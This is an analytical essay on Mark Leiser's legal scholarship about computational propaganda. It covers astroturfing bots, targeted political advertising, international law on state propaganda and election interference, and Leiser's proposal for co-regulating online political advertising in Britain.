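# Mark Leiser on Computational Propaganda and the Lessons of International Law

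## Who is Mark Leiser, and what does Leiser mean by computational propaganda?

Computational propaganda is propaganda spread through automation, profiles of individual users and the targeting systems of online advertising. Mark Leiser, a scholar of digital law, has written about it since 2016. His main work on the subject, *Regulating Computational Propaganda*, appeared in the Cambridge International Law Journal in 2019. In it, he reviews two centuries of attempts to restrain propaganda between states, finds them weak, and recommends that national regulators supervise political advertising.

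Leiser earned a law degree from the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow in 2010 and a doctorate there in 2018. A staff profile from the Riga Graduate School of Law lists teaching posts at the London School of Economics and the University of Leicester, an assistant professorship at Leiden from July 2018, and another at VU Amsterdam from 2022 to 2024. Older biographies list him as a visiting professor in Riga. He is now an associate professor there and directs the firm DigiData Consulting, according to Leiser's *Open-Access Digital Law Lecture Series* (2026). Much of his recent work concerns deceptive design, meaning interfaces or underlying systems that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The European Commission and the OECD have drawn on that research, according to Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Mark Leiser*.

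### The 2016 article on astroturfing

Leiser was still a doctoral student when he published *AstroTurfing, 'CyberTurfing' and other online persuasion campaigns* (2016). Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public support. The practice is older than the internet. Early in the twentieth century, Hugh Moore printed a pamphlet called the Cup-Campaigner, which urged readers to use paper cups instead of the metal dipper at the well, for hygiene. The pamphlet did not mention that Moore had co-founded the company that later became Dixie Cup. The tobacco industry later answered health campaigners by funding a National Smokers Alliance, which looked like a popular movement because the public could not see who was paying for it.

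Leiser calls the online form "CyberTurfing", and bots are one of its main tools. A bot is a program that automatically runs a social media account or carries out another online task. It can search Twitter for chosen words or hashtags, reply to the people who use them, and approach users with thousands of followers. The bot usually has few followers, so its own posts have little influence. Its purpose is to get someone influential to repeat the message. Real people then spread it further, most of them unaware that they have joined a campaign.

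To explain why computational propaganda persuades people, Leiser draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that people make many judgements with heuristics, or mental shortcuts. The most relevant here is the repetition heuristic, the belief that a claim is more credible when more people report it. In the experiments he describes, a favourable piece of information counted for more when several members of a group held it than when only one did. A related shortcut, the multiple source effect, leads people to trust ideas that several sources appear to confirm. Retweets and likes create that appearance. A reader who sees a claim on forty accounts may treat them as forty independent sources, even if they all copied a single post.

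The shortcut is often sensible because independent reports are evidence. It fails when the reports share a hidden origin, which is what a CyberTurfing campaign tries to arrange. The experiments concern people pooling information in groups. Leiser infers that the same habit operates on social media, but he did not test the mechanism on bots. He also notes that these campaigns are hard to detect once a message has caught on, because it then spreads in the same pattern as a genuine one.

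The legal half of the article contrasts the rules for commerce with those for politics. European Union law banned traders from posing as consumers under any circumstances. In Britain the offence could bring a fine of up to £5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. In 2013 New York's attorney general reached a settlement with nineteen companies over fake online reviews, with penalties totalling $350,000. Leiser found enforcement of the commercial rules patchy, but he found little law at all that covered a firm faking public support for a party or a cause. British election law controlled campaign spending, and only for set periods before a vote. Leiser considered political deception more harmful than the commercial kind because it distorts democratic debate. He also argued that the firms behind it could be regulated as businesses, since they work for money.

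### From "fake news" to computational propaganda

By 2019 Leiser had widened the subject to deceptive political content in general, popularly called "fake news". He regards the phrase as spoiled. Following the media scholar Damian Tambini, he observes that many of its users benefit from it. Populist politicians use it to dismiss critical reporting, losing sides use it to cast doubt on results, and established news brands hope it will win readers back.

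The legal scholar Paul Bernal offers a more careful definition of fake news, as falsehoods presented as both real and news. Leiser still finds this too narrow. He argues that it would exclude an article claiming that the earth is flat, because no credible journalist would treat the claim as newsworthy. He also thinks that Bernal plays down the means of delivery, such as customised advertising and organised trolling.

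In 2018 an expert group set up by the European Commission replaced the term "fake news" with "disinformation". According to Leiser, the group meant untrue or misleading material that its makers produce and spread "to intentionally cause public harm or for profit". He objects that this mixes a motive (profit) with an effect on society (public harm), and that a targeted advertisement on its own would almost never meet either test. One possible reply is that the definition covers intended harm, so a single advertisement could qualify if its makers meant it to contribute to a larger harm.

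His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the group excluded defamation even though some of the best-known fake stories are libels. Leiser's examples include a claim on Iranian state media that a British member of parliament had been involved in selling oil to raise funds for the Islamic State group.

Leiser first defined fake news in 2017, using the structure of a criminal offence. His definition required an act (a media transmission that advanced a commercial or political agenda) and a guilty mind (the intention to deceive). He came to think that this ignored people who pass on fake stories innocently and the different methods of spreading them. In 2019 he therefore redefined fake news as "a deceptive form of authentic-looking content, publishing or advertising" that seeks to exploit cognitive biases and errors of judgement for a commercial or political agenda. He added that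 its creator does not submit to content regulation.

The new definition covers advertising, which Leiser needs for the rest of his argument. It also doesn't require the content to be false, so a true but misleadingly presented story could qualify. It could still include satire by accident, which Leiser lists among the challenges for regulators. The added condition about regulation is also a problem. Britain's advertising codes exempted political advertising, so political advertisers had no code to submit to and met the condition automatically. If Parliament created a code for political advertising, a deceptive advertisement from an advertiser who accepted the regulator's authority would no longer count as fake news.

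Leiser defines propaganda as a transmission across international borders that aims to disrupt, manipulate, persuade, dissuade or misinform its recipients in a predetermined way. It need not be based on fact. He uses "computational" partly to describe how the message travels, but mainly to describe the efficiency and scale that digital technology adds to a campaign. A campaign can use software to send different messages to thousands of groups, track who responds and adjust, whereas a printed leaflet is the same for everyone who receives it.

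The reference to borders fits poorly with the rest of the article. Leiser omits it when he first defines propaganda in the introduction, and one of his main examples is Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, a domestic campaign that the later definition, read strictly, would exclude. His account of the technology applies equally to domestic and foreign campaigns, but the international law he hopes to learn from is mostly about foreign ones.

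### How a targeted campaign worked, 2016 to 2019

The campaign that Leiser describes ran on Facebook as it operated between about 2016 and 2019. The organisers first gathered personal data from data brokers and platforms, then analysed it to attribute personality traits to particular users. Leiser cites research by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, who found that a computer given ten of a person's Facebook likes judged that person's personality more accurately than a work colleague could. With 300 likes, it did better than a spouse.

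The organisers then wrote political advertisements and fake stories to suit those traits. They refined them by A/B testing, which means showing different versions to similar groups and keeping the one that draws the better response. Leiser quotes a Bloomberg report that the Trump campaign produced "100,000 distinct pieces of creative content" and showed those that performed best to wider audiences.

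Facebook was automating this work for commercial advertisers at the time. *Dynamic Creative* (Aziz, 2017) introduced a Facebook tool that automatically combined an advertiser's pictures, headlines and texts and found the combinations that performed best. In a hypothetical case, five pictures, five headlines and four texts would yield 100 versions. The tool shows how easy it had become to vary an advertisement, but it is not evidence of what political campaigns did. According to *About Dynamic Creative*, an undated help page from the software vendor ConnectIO, the tool did not work with political content.

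The organisers could deliver their messages through dark posts, which are paid advertisements visible only to the people they target. They sent these to "custom audiences" they had selected, and Leiser writes that in some cases the audience was a single user. Opponents and journalists could not easily answer messages they never saw. The organisers measured who clicked, liked or shared, fed the results back into their models, and used what they learned to design the next round.

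### The claim about pooled likes

One Facebook feature connects this account with Leiser's earlier work on astroturfing. Leiser writes that Facebook added up the likes and shares of an advertiser's different custom advertisements, so that each looked far more popular than it was. Suppose a campaign sends 100 versions of an advertisement to 100 audiences, and each version collects 50 likes. If Leiser is right, every version displays 5,000 likes. A voter looking at a message about immigration might then see likes that other people gave to a message about hospitals.

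Leiser cites a marketing agency's blog post that, as it now reads, does not support him. Nelson explains in *Facebook Dark Posts* that each new advertisement received its own identifying number, or post ID, and gathered its own likes. Advertisers could pool likes only by reusing one post, with the same picture, text and link, for several audiences. Revealbot, an advertising software company, likewise states in its help page *What is Post ID Export* that even an exact duplicate started with no likes unless the advertiser linked it to the original post. Facebook's current documentation for its automated variants, *Dynamic Creative*, does not mention pooled likes.

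In the invented campaign, the 100 different versions would have shown 50 likes each, while one advertisement reused unchanged for 100 audiences would have shown 5,000. Everyone who liked that advertisement would have seen the same message, which makes the charge of astroturfing much weaker. Viewers still could not tell which audiences the advertiser had chosen, or why.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since moved closer to what Leiser described. Jon Loomer's *Combine Likes and Reactions for Similar Ads* quotes a setting under which Meta combines likes across advertisements whose text and images are "the same or similar". Swipe Insight's *Meta Advertisers Can Now Combine Likes and Reactions on Similar Ads* (2025) dates the setting to April 2025, six years after Leiser's article. It is unclear how similar the advertisements must be. *Social Influence in Social Advertising*, from Baylor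 University's Keller Center, suggests that a higher count does not always help, because showing only one or a few likes may draw the most clicks, especially for well-known brands.

### Cambridge Analytica and engineered polarisation

Leiser's most prominent example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile American voters before the 2016 election. According to Leiser, the firm found out which social causes had interested particular users and sent them matching dark posts. He relies on press reports and on an April 2017 paper about malicious use of the platform in general, in which Facebook identified targeted data collection, content creation and false amplification as the main features of such operations. These sources describe the technique but do not show how much personality profiling added to ordinary targeting by age, place or interest.

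Leiser argues that many such campaigns aim to produce "engineered polarisation", or deliberately created social division. He holds that advertisements from unidentified sources polarise people's beliefs, and he cites experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues in support. As he summarises them, however, the experiments concerned identified advocates. People divided more sharply when someone who shared their values made an argument they were inclined to accept, and someone whose values they rejected made the opposing one. This finding does not directly support his claim about anonymous advertisements, and it raises the possibility that naming the advertiser could deepen division.

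Leiser concentrates on paid advertising partly because he thinks ordinary users do little of the spreading. He cites a study by Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker, which found that only 8.5% of Facebook users had shared any article from a fake news site. But he also reports that Russian operators' advertisements on Facebook reached an estimated 11.4 million people, while their 80,000 unpaid posts reached 126 million. Rules confined to political advertising would have missed most of that audience.

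## Does international law forbid one state's propaganda against another?

An international rule against propaganda could cover unpaid posts as well as advertisements, because it would bind the government behind a campaign regardless of the means used. Leiser looked for such a rule in the history of international law and found only narrow prohibitions.

### The custom and the quarrel over private propaganda

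Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Leiser writes that, since the French Revolution, custom has barred states from sending hostile communications about one another across borders. He relies on Vernon Van Dyke, whose 1940 survey found only one treaty that expressly broke the custom, a pact of the late 1860s in which Greece and Serbia agreed to direct propaganda at Turkey. This is weak evidence that states obeyed the custom, because a government that spreads propaganda abroad has little reason to announce it in a treaty.

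States disagreed more openly about propaganda by private citizens. In 1802 Napoleon declared it a "general maxim" of international law that states must suppress such propaganda and punish those who spread it. Britain rejected the claim. Belgium later criminalized private activities against foreign governments, but when Bismarck complained about private propaganda, the Belgian government denied that any doctrine made the state responsible for it.

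Some governments did agree to accept responsibility for private propaganda. Leiser lists the Treaty of Amiens, the Carlsbad Decrees of the German Confederation in 1819 and an Austro-Serbian convention of 1881. Others tried to control private propaganda without accepting responsibility for it. He concludes that customary law was left "consistently violated and in a state of confusion". A similar dispute arises today over the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran many of the fake accounts aimed at American voters, because a government can say that it did nothing itself if a company runs the campaign.

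### The 1936 broadcasting convention

Early in the twentieth century, several telegraph and telephone agreements allowed a state to refuse messages it considered dangerous to its peace and security. In the 1920s and 1930s, governments also wrote anti-propaganda clauses into treaties of friendship and non-aggression. Radio weakened the first of these defences because broadcasts crossed borders without going through a telegraph office that could hold them back.

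The League of Nations responded in 1936 with the Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace, which Leiser describes as the first multilateral effort against propaganda in peacetime. Its signatories had to prohibit public and private broadcasters from airing propaganda or false news. Both Britain, which opposed interference with the press, and the Soviet Union, which favoured state control, signed it.

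The convention's signatories had little trust in it. The Soviet Union reserved the right to jam foreign broadcasts, and Spain reserved the right to stop any propaganda liable to "affect internal order". Governments licensed transmitters and began closing clandestine stations. The convention had no enforcement mechanism, and within three years of its signing the war had filled the airwaves with the kind of broadcasts the convention was meant to prevent.

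### Free flow of information against state control

The United Nations General Assembly returned to the problem at its first session in 1946, with German and Italian propaganda in mind. It acknowledged that people could abuse freedom of information with "malicious intent", but its members could not agree on a remedy. Britain and the United States generally favoured a marketplace of ideas, in which a free flow of information would correct falsehoods. The West also had a practical reason to want this, since it sought information from behind the Iron Curtain. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted governments to answer for the media, or to control them outright. A draft convention on freedom of information even affirmed a "right to listen", and allowed peacetime censorship of international news only for military security.

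The West largely won, and Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty adopted in 1966, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across borders. Article 20 reflects a compromise with the Soviet side. It requires states to ban propaganda for war, as well as advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States had approved Article 19 but did not ratify the Covenant until 1992. Leiser attributes this mainly to the limits on speech in the two articles.

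Hwang and Rosen (2017), in *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger*, asked how far Article 20 could restrain online influence campaigns. The United Nations interprets "propaganda for war" to include any propaganda that threatens or results in an act of aggression, whether its aims are domestic or foreign. But a campaign could undermine trust in a government, unsettle markets or mislead voters without inciting war or hatred, and so fall outside the article.

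Enforcement is weak even where the article applies. Many states have declined to put the ban on war propaganda into their own law, saying that the term is poorly defined and that the ban threatens free expression. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, can do little more than ask a government to report on what it has done. In 2015, 79 countries were late with their reports, and 42 of them were more than ten years late or had never reported.

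### Peaceful regime change and the UN declarations

Leiser also concludes from this history that the existing ban on subversive propaganda does not cover propaganda aimed at peaceful regime change. A foreign government breaks the law if it urges an armed uprising, but the ban does not apply if it secretly helps one candidate win an election.

He supports the point in a footnote that cites three General Assembly declarations. The 1965 declaration on intervention fits his reading well, since it forbids states to assist or incite activities directed at the "violent overthrow" of another state's regime. The 1949 resolution, *Essentials of Peace*, fits less well because it calls on states to refrain from acts aimed at "subverting the will of the people in any State", which could cover election rigging or manipulation without violence. Leiser describes the third text, the Friendly Relations Declaration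 of 1970, as directed mainly at propaganda for war, but it also contains a much broader sentence, under which every state may choose its political system "without interference in any form by another State".

General Assembly declarations do not bind states as treaties do, but they can be evidence of customary law. The International Court of Justice used the 1965 and 1970 declarations as such evidence when it set out the modern rule of non-intervention. Leiser cites both declarations but never applies the rule that the court drew from them. His conclusion about peaceful regime change therefore concerns the ban on subversive propaganda and leaves open whether a covert election campaign might be an unlawful intervention.

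### The Nicaragua test

The rule comes from *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that a prohibited intervention must concern matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. It added that intervention is wrongful "when it uses methods of coercion", and called coercion the essence of prohibited intervention.

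In *Regulating the Frontiers of Hybrid-Warfare*, Wheatley (2019) divides the test into four parts. One state must deliberately target another. The target must be a matter that the victim is entitled to decide for itself. The method must be coercive. The act must not be a lawful countermeasure, meaning an otherwise illegal response to an earlier breach by the other state. The attempt need not succeed, since the court never asked whether the United States had overthrown Nicaragua's government.

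An election easily satisfies the second part of the rule, but coercion is harder to establish. In the usual example, a gunman demands your money or your life, and the victim knows about the threat and gives in unwillingly. Covert persuasion meets neither condition, because voters do not know that a foreign government is addressing them and they vote as they wish. The pressure also falls on the public, whereas the rule protects the state.

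Secret tampering with a vote count raises part of the same problem. If hackers alter the election commission's computers so that the wrong candidate wins, the commission announces the false result without feeling any pressure. Wheatley answers that coercion can bypass the will, as when someone seizes your hand and forces it to sign a document. The hackers use the commission as an instrument in the same way. The analogy works for tampering, but it does not extend easily to a voter who reads a false story and then makes up their own mind.

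### The case for doubt

Duncan Hollis, an American professor of international law, raised the problem days after the first leak of emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee. In Opinio Juris' *Russia and the DNC Hack* (2016), he saw little evidence that Russia, even if it was responsible, was trying to coerce any particular result. He still thought that the leak, as distinct from the theft, might breach the 1970 declaration's wider ban on "interference in any form". But that reading would also cover a great deal of ordinary diplomacy. Wheatley's example is Barack Obama, who openly tried to influence the Brexit referendum by warning that Britain would go to the "back of the queue" for a trade deal.

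Two years later, Hollis (2018) was more doubtful. In *The Influence of War; The War for Influence*, he compared influence operations by their transparency, deception, purpose, scale and effects. He found that, with a few exceptions such as incitement to genocide, the way they work by changing what people think raised serious questions about whether international law could govern them. The main rules between states developed around armies, territory and government functions.

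Hwang and Rosen make a related argument about sovereignty. The most widely accepted criteria for statehood, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, are a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. They do not include the population's beliefs. A state that treated propaganda as a violation of its sovereignty would therefore have to equate intruding on public opinion with intruding on its territory, and other states might not accept this.

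This argument is weaker than it seems, because the Montevideo criteria determine which entities count as states, not everything that a state's sovereignty protects. The Nicaragua judgment explicitly protects the choice of a political system, which in a democracy depends on what voters believe. Hwang and Rosen have a stronger argument about self-defence. That right depends on an armed attack, which governments have traditionally understood as physical force, and a looser definition would give them a pretext for war.

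### Finding more room in the existing rule

Wheatley argues that coercion can also work on the mind. He models this on "gaslighting", in which an abuser makes a victim doubt their own judgement until they obey. A government could similarly mix truth with lies over a long period until a population can no longer make a meaningful choice. Such a campaign would be illegal if a reasonable observer concluded that this was its objective.

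Wheatley does not extend the argument to every lie. In his hypothetical case, an intelligence agency releases a fabricated sex video to turn conservative voters against their president. He classes the video as manipulation, because the voters can still decide, although on false information. Fake news on its own is therefore lawful under the non-intervention rule, and only a sustained campaign to destroy the public's ability to choose would breach it.

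That is a high threshold. Wheatley himself writes that outside powers have found it almost impossible to control the information available in another country, although he thinks social media is making it easier. Most foreign campaigns compete with domestic parties, newspapers and one another. Their organisers may hope to move a few per cent of voters, which is enough to swing a close election but falls well short of leaving the public with no choice. Engineered polarisation is also hard to classify as coercion, because coercion normally aims at a particular decision, whereas a campaign to divide people may succeed whichever side wins.

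Corn's *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention* proposes a lower threshold, under which covert deception would itself count as coercion. Domestic criminal law punishes fraud because it subverts the victim's free will, and sometimes accepts deception in place of force as an element of other crimes. Corn also argues that lawyers give the Nicaragua judgment too much weight, because the case mainly concerned forcible measures and the judges did not need to define coercion for other kinds. His proposal would cover the fabricated video, but it concerns how states should develop the rule, and many states practise deception themselves. Corn acknowledges that the United States did so during the Cold War.

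Other scholars would frame the question differently. Jens Ohlin, in *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, thinks that intervention poorly describes what happened in 2016 and prefers self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political future. Lahmann (2020), in *Information Operations and the Question of Illegitimate Interference under International Law*, suggests that a future ban should cover deceptive conduct, not the content of speech. Fake accounts would then matter more than false statements, and courts would have less reason to judge political claims.

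More than a hundred international lawyers, including Hollis and Wheatley, signed *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, published by the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict. They agreed that states must refrain from information operations that would violate sovereignty or non-intervention. They could agree on this because they did not specify when an operation violates either principle.

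An earlier Oxford statement, summarised in the blog post *Interference* (2020), deals specifically with elections. Its list of protected processes includes balloting, verification and the information voters receive about how to take part. The statement also includes a duty of due diligence, which broadly requires states to take reasonable steps against harmful operations launched from their own territory. This duty resembles the one Napoleon demanded from Britain, but is more limited.

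Hollis has since taken a middle position. In *Information Operations under International Law*, van Benthem, Dias and Hollis (2023) find that existing rules cover some of the harm but are only partially effective, because they are complex and hard to apply and enforce.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in early polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Declassified intelligence documents then described a coordinated TikTok campaign in his favour and cyberattacks on election systems. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. It applied Romanian law, so it did not have to decide whether another state had committed a prohibited intervention.

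Choosing a president is clearly a matter for Romania alone. The cyberattacks would be the easiest part of the case if they were meant to alter votes or prevent the count, since even a failed attempt can be coercive. An attack meant only to steal information would be closer to espionage, which international law has never clearly banned.

The TikTok campaign is harder to classify. It was not coercion in the ordinary sense, because Romanian voters had other candidates and other sources of news, and nobody threatened them. Wheatley's approach would require evidence that the organisers meant to destroy voters' capacity to choose, and a short burst of promotion on one platform looks more like manipulation. Corn's approach would probably cover the campaign if a foreign government had secretly organised support that appeared spontaneous. The annulment does not settle the question, because a Romanian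 court annulled the election under Romania's own rules for a fair election.

Any claim against Russia would also have to prove that Russia was responsible. Hollis separates this into a factual question and a legal one. Investigators must first identify the people who ran the operation, who may have planted clues that point to somebody else. Lawyers must then connect those people to a government. The connection is automatic for soldiers and intelligence officers. For contractors or volunteers, it depends on how closely the government controlled them, and international courts have used different standards. The Nicaragua judgment required "effective control", meaning control over the particular operation. In the *Tadić* case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control" of an organised group.

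In Romania, even the facts were hard to establish. The documents released before the annulment suggested Russian involvement but did not include proof that Moscow had ordered or paid for the TikTok campaign. Later in December, Romanian press reports traced part of the promotion to a contract financed by the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. Pijpers (2025), in *Disinformation in cyberspace*, briefly mentions the election as a case of Russian interference, but cites as support a news report that the European Union was asking TikTok about Russia's role.

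Proof that a government secretly paid Romanian influencers would help Romania's case, even without proof that it controlled their videos. In the Nicaragua case, the United States broke the rule through its own support for the contras. By the same reasoning, the government would be responsible for the financing itself. Romania would still have to show that the financing was coercive.

### The positions of governments and the European Union

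Western governments have been clearest about interference with voting itself. In 2016 Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, said that manipulating another country's election results or interfering with its ability to hold an election would be a clear violation of international law. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, took the same view in 2018 of cyber operations that alter a result. Neither statement, as Wheatley quotes them, covers a campaign that changes voters' minds without tampering with ballots. Germany went somewhat further in 2021 and accepted that online disinformation could amount to intervention, but its example was a campaign that seriously disrupted the vote by inciting riots.

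Such statements matter because customary law develops from what states do and what they say the law requires. Hollis warned in 2016 that if governments failed to object to hacking and leaking on legal grounds, others might infer that it was lawful. A finding of illegality would also allow the victim to take countermeasures, whereas a government that faces merely unfriendly conduct can respond only with measures that are legal anyway, such as expelling diplomats. Governments have acted without waiting for the legal question to be settled. According to Leiser, US Cyber Command took the Internet Research Agency offline during the 2018 midterm elections.

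The European Union has relied mainly on its own powers. Its foreign service set up a team in 2015 to monitor and counter Russian disinformation. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik despite protests from journalists, and its General Court upheld the ban on RT France. In October 2024, the EU created a sanctions regime for Russian activities that destabilise other countries, including information manipulation and attempts to undermine elections. The EU can use these powers without first proving that Russia committed a prohibited intervention.

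Pijpers applies international law to Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that targeted France, Germany and other countries between 2022 and 2024 by copying the websites of real news organisations and filling the copies with fake articles. He concludes that it breached those countries' sovereignty by interfering with their political independence, but was a prohibited intervention only on some readings of the law. A government can exploit that uncertainty by reading the rule against intervention narrowly when it runs a campaign and broadly when it is the target.

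## What does Leiser propose, and would it work?

International law has no settled ban on covert persuasion, so Leiser looks for a remedy in national rules on political advertising. Because such rules restrict speech, he first asks whether freedom of expression includes a right to spread propaganda.

### Is there a right to spread propaganda?

Leiser gives two reasons for protecting even false speech. The first is the marketplace of ideas theory, which relies on other citizens to rebut falsehoods. The second is personal autonomy, the idea that people are entitled to form and express their own beliefs. On this view, censorship is an affront to their dignity even when the censor is right about the facts.

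Computational propaganda fits the first theory badly, because opponents cannot rebut a dark post they never see. It is also hard to reconcile with the second, because a campaign that profiles people to exploit their errors of judgement does not obviously help them form their own beliefs.

The 2019 article never quite answers whether propaganda has special protection, but it sets out what would follow in British law either way. If propaganda had no special protection, courts would review a regulator's controls lightly, for instance by asking whether they were reasonable. If it was protected, the government would have to show that each restriction was proportionate. In a later interview for Leiden University's *Fall of Misinformation Series*, Leiser said more plainly that users generally have a right to post content that is deceptive but not illegal.

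He bases that right partly on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and the other members of the Council of Europe. The first paragraph protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information. The second allows restrictions that are prescribed by law, serve one of several listed aims, such as national security or the rights of others, and are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights takes "necessary" to mean that the restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim. The court leaves little room for restrictions on political speech.

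One of Leiser's arguments might avoid these conditions. He writes that computational propaganda is the output of an algorithm and not a human voice, so the bodies that regulate commercial advertising should treat it as deceptive communication. States have more freedom to control commercial advertising. But a person still writes or commissions the message, and the court has looked at what an advertisement is about, not how the advertiser delivers it. In *TV Vest v Norway* (2008), it held that a paid television advertisement for a party was political speech, not product marketing. A targeted advertisement for a candidate would probably count as political speech too.

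### What subsidiarity can and cannot justify

Leiser's main legal argument rests on subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority acts only where a lower one cannot. As a political philosophy, subsidiarity allows the state to step in when individuals and communities cannot solve a problem themselves, and he thinks voters cannot deal with deceptive targeting alone. Under the Convention, it means that national authorities first balance conflicting rights and the Strasbourg court supervises them. Leiser concludes that national authorities may restrict propaganda and that the court will tend to accept a balance that legislators have struck carefully.

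Leiser is right about the court's general attitude. Subsidiarity affects who decides first and how closely the court checks the decision, but it does not itself justify a restriction. If a parliament banned all online criticism of ministers in the month before an election, a national authority would have weighed the competing interests, but the ban would still violate Article 10. Leiser mentions the necessity test at the end of his proposal but does not work through it.

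The cases he cites support his argument less than he suggests. He quotes the court's statement in *Bowman v United Kingdom* (1998) that states may need restrictions "of a type which would not usually be acceptable" around an election. But Britain lost that case. Its election law barred unauthorised campaigners from spending more than £5 to promote or oppose a candidate, and prosecutors had charged an anti-abortion campaigner over leaflets for voters in Halifax. The court found by fourteen votes to six that the limit was disproportionate.

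*Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013) gives him more support. The applicant, which campaigned against the use of animals in commerce, science and leisure, wanted to show a television advertisement about the treatment of primates. The body that cleared broadcast advertisements refused it because the group's aims were mainly political and British law banned paid political advertising on television and radio. The court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight.

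The majority gave great weight to how Britain had reached its decision. Expert and parliamentary bodies had examined the ban, Parliament had passed it in 2003 without a dissenting vote, and judges at two levels had reviewed it in detail. The ban also covered only paid advertisements on television and radio, so the group could still use newspapers, posters and the internet.

Leiser takes his account of the court's deference from a speech that its president, Dean Spielmann, gave a few months later. Spielmann had dissented, joining an opinion that the ban violated Article 10, partly because the internet and social networks were becoming as influential as broadcasting. Five other dissenters thought the court had given too much weight to Parliament's careful procedure. They compared the ban to locking "the gates to the cricket field" in order to level the pitch.

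*TV Vest* is the most difficult precedent for Leiser because it concerned a political party shortly before a vote. Norway banned political advertising on television and fined a broadcaster for showing advertisements for the small Pensioners Party before the 2003 local elections. The Norwegian government argued that the ban stopped rich parties from buying an advantage. The court replied that the Pensioners Party was the kind of party the ban was supposed to help. News programmes hardly mentioned it, and advertising was its only way to reach television viewers. The judges unanimously found a violation. Britain, unlike Norway, gave parties free airtime, which helps explain why the court upheld its ban five years later.

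Together, the judgments suggest that a state may regulate political advertising if it has examined the alternatives and left campaigners, especially those with little money, a real way to reach voters.

### The 2019 scheme

Leiser starts from a gap in the British rules as they stood in 2019. Parties could not buy advertisements on television or radio, but they could buy as many online as election spending limits allowed, and no regulator checked their content. During the 2015 general election, parties spent £1.6 million on Facebook and Google, about twice what they spent on campaign broadcasts and five times what they spent on newspapers. Leiser calls this a regulatory anomaly and writes that the law prohibited political advertising on "legacy media outlets". That is too broad, since his own figures include spending on newspapers. The anomaly was that the law treated broadcasting differently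 from all other media.

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry body that applies Britain's advertising codes, stopped dealing with political advertisements after the 1997 election. It feared that a ruling against one party would make it look partisan, and it could not rule fast enough to affect a campaign. Its authority also depends on advertisers' consent, which political parties had never given.

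Leiser proposes co-regulation, in which an industry body applies the rules while a public regulator holds legal power behind it. Britain already regulated broadcast advertising in this way. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had contracted the work to the ASA and kept the power to amend the code. Under his scheme for political advertising:

- Ofcom would license political advertisers.
- The ASA would oversee their advertising practices under a new code.
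- Platforms would break the law if they carried advertisements from unlicensed advertisers during restricted periods.
- Platforms would keep a copy of every political advertisement in a public archive, in a form that computers can read and search.

The duty on platforms gives the scheme a chance against foreign campaigns. Leiser accepts that it would be futile to ask Russian trolls to obey an English court, or Macedonian teenagers who publish fake news for money to sign a voluntary code. A platform that sells advertising in Britain is easier to find and punish. But an advertiser could still hide behind a local front, and Ofcom would have to discover who was really paying.

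The archive would record who owned each advertisement, how long it was visible, how users interacted with it and which web page it led to. Facebook had already opened a more limited archive in the EU by 2019 under a voluntary code, but Leiser wanted the law to require one from every platform that sells political advertising. Opponents and journalists could then see and answer messages that had gone only to selected voters, which would restore one of the missing conditions for a marketplace of ideas.

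The archive is the easiest of these measures to defend under Article 10, since advertisers can still say whatever they like. The licence is harder to defend, and Leiser does not say what an applicant would have to show. If Ofcom had to license anyone who proved their identity and where their money came from, at little or no cost, the burden would be small. A high fee or a slow procedure could shut out small parties like the Pensioners Party, and a power to refuse applicants for their opinions would almost certainly breach Article 10.

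The code raises the greatest difficulty. In *Animal Defenders*, the court accepted Britain's fear that judging political advertisers and advertisements one by one could lead to delay, litigation and accusations of bias. That fear helped to justify a blanket ban on broadcast political advertising, and it also counts against a system in which the ASA would have to decide whether a particular party's advertisement was deceptive. Ofcom's legal backing would remove the need for the consent that parties had withheld, but it would not make the ASA faster or protect it from accusations of bias. A code limited to matters such as hidden sponsors and faked endorsements would involve fewer political judgements.

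A government would also need evidence of harm. Leiser cites a field experiment by Katherine Haenschen and Jay Jennings, in which targeted advertisements raised turnout among young voters in competitive districts but affected fewer than 2% of voters. An effect of that size could decide a close election. But the experiment measured turnout, so it provides little evidence about whether deceptive advertisements change how people vote.

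### Three levels, and the earlier plan

Leiser ends by dividing regulation into three levels. At user level, people should be free to argue and share as they do now. At system level, the law should control the use of personal data to target and deliver propaganda. At content level, advertising rules should govern what campaigns show to voters. If a party profiles anxious pensioners and sends them a misleading advertisement about hospitals, the profiling belongs to the system level and the advertisement to the content level. A pensioner who believes the advertisement and posts the claim for friends is acting at user level and would remain free to do so.

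Leiser thinks data protection law is not enough on its own. Even if regulators made consent to personality profiling almost impossible to obtain, campaigns could still target people by broad demographic group.

The levels differ from Leiser's 2016 plan, which dealt with astroturfing. In that plan, he wanted to regulate the messenger "rather than the message", so that the law could control the firms that faked public support without judging anyone's politics. The social part of the plan would warn users about the consequences of passing on an astroturfed message, and the technical part would look for unusual retweeting patterns before a campaign caught on. The legal part relied on the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and political finance in Britain.

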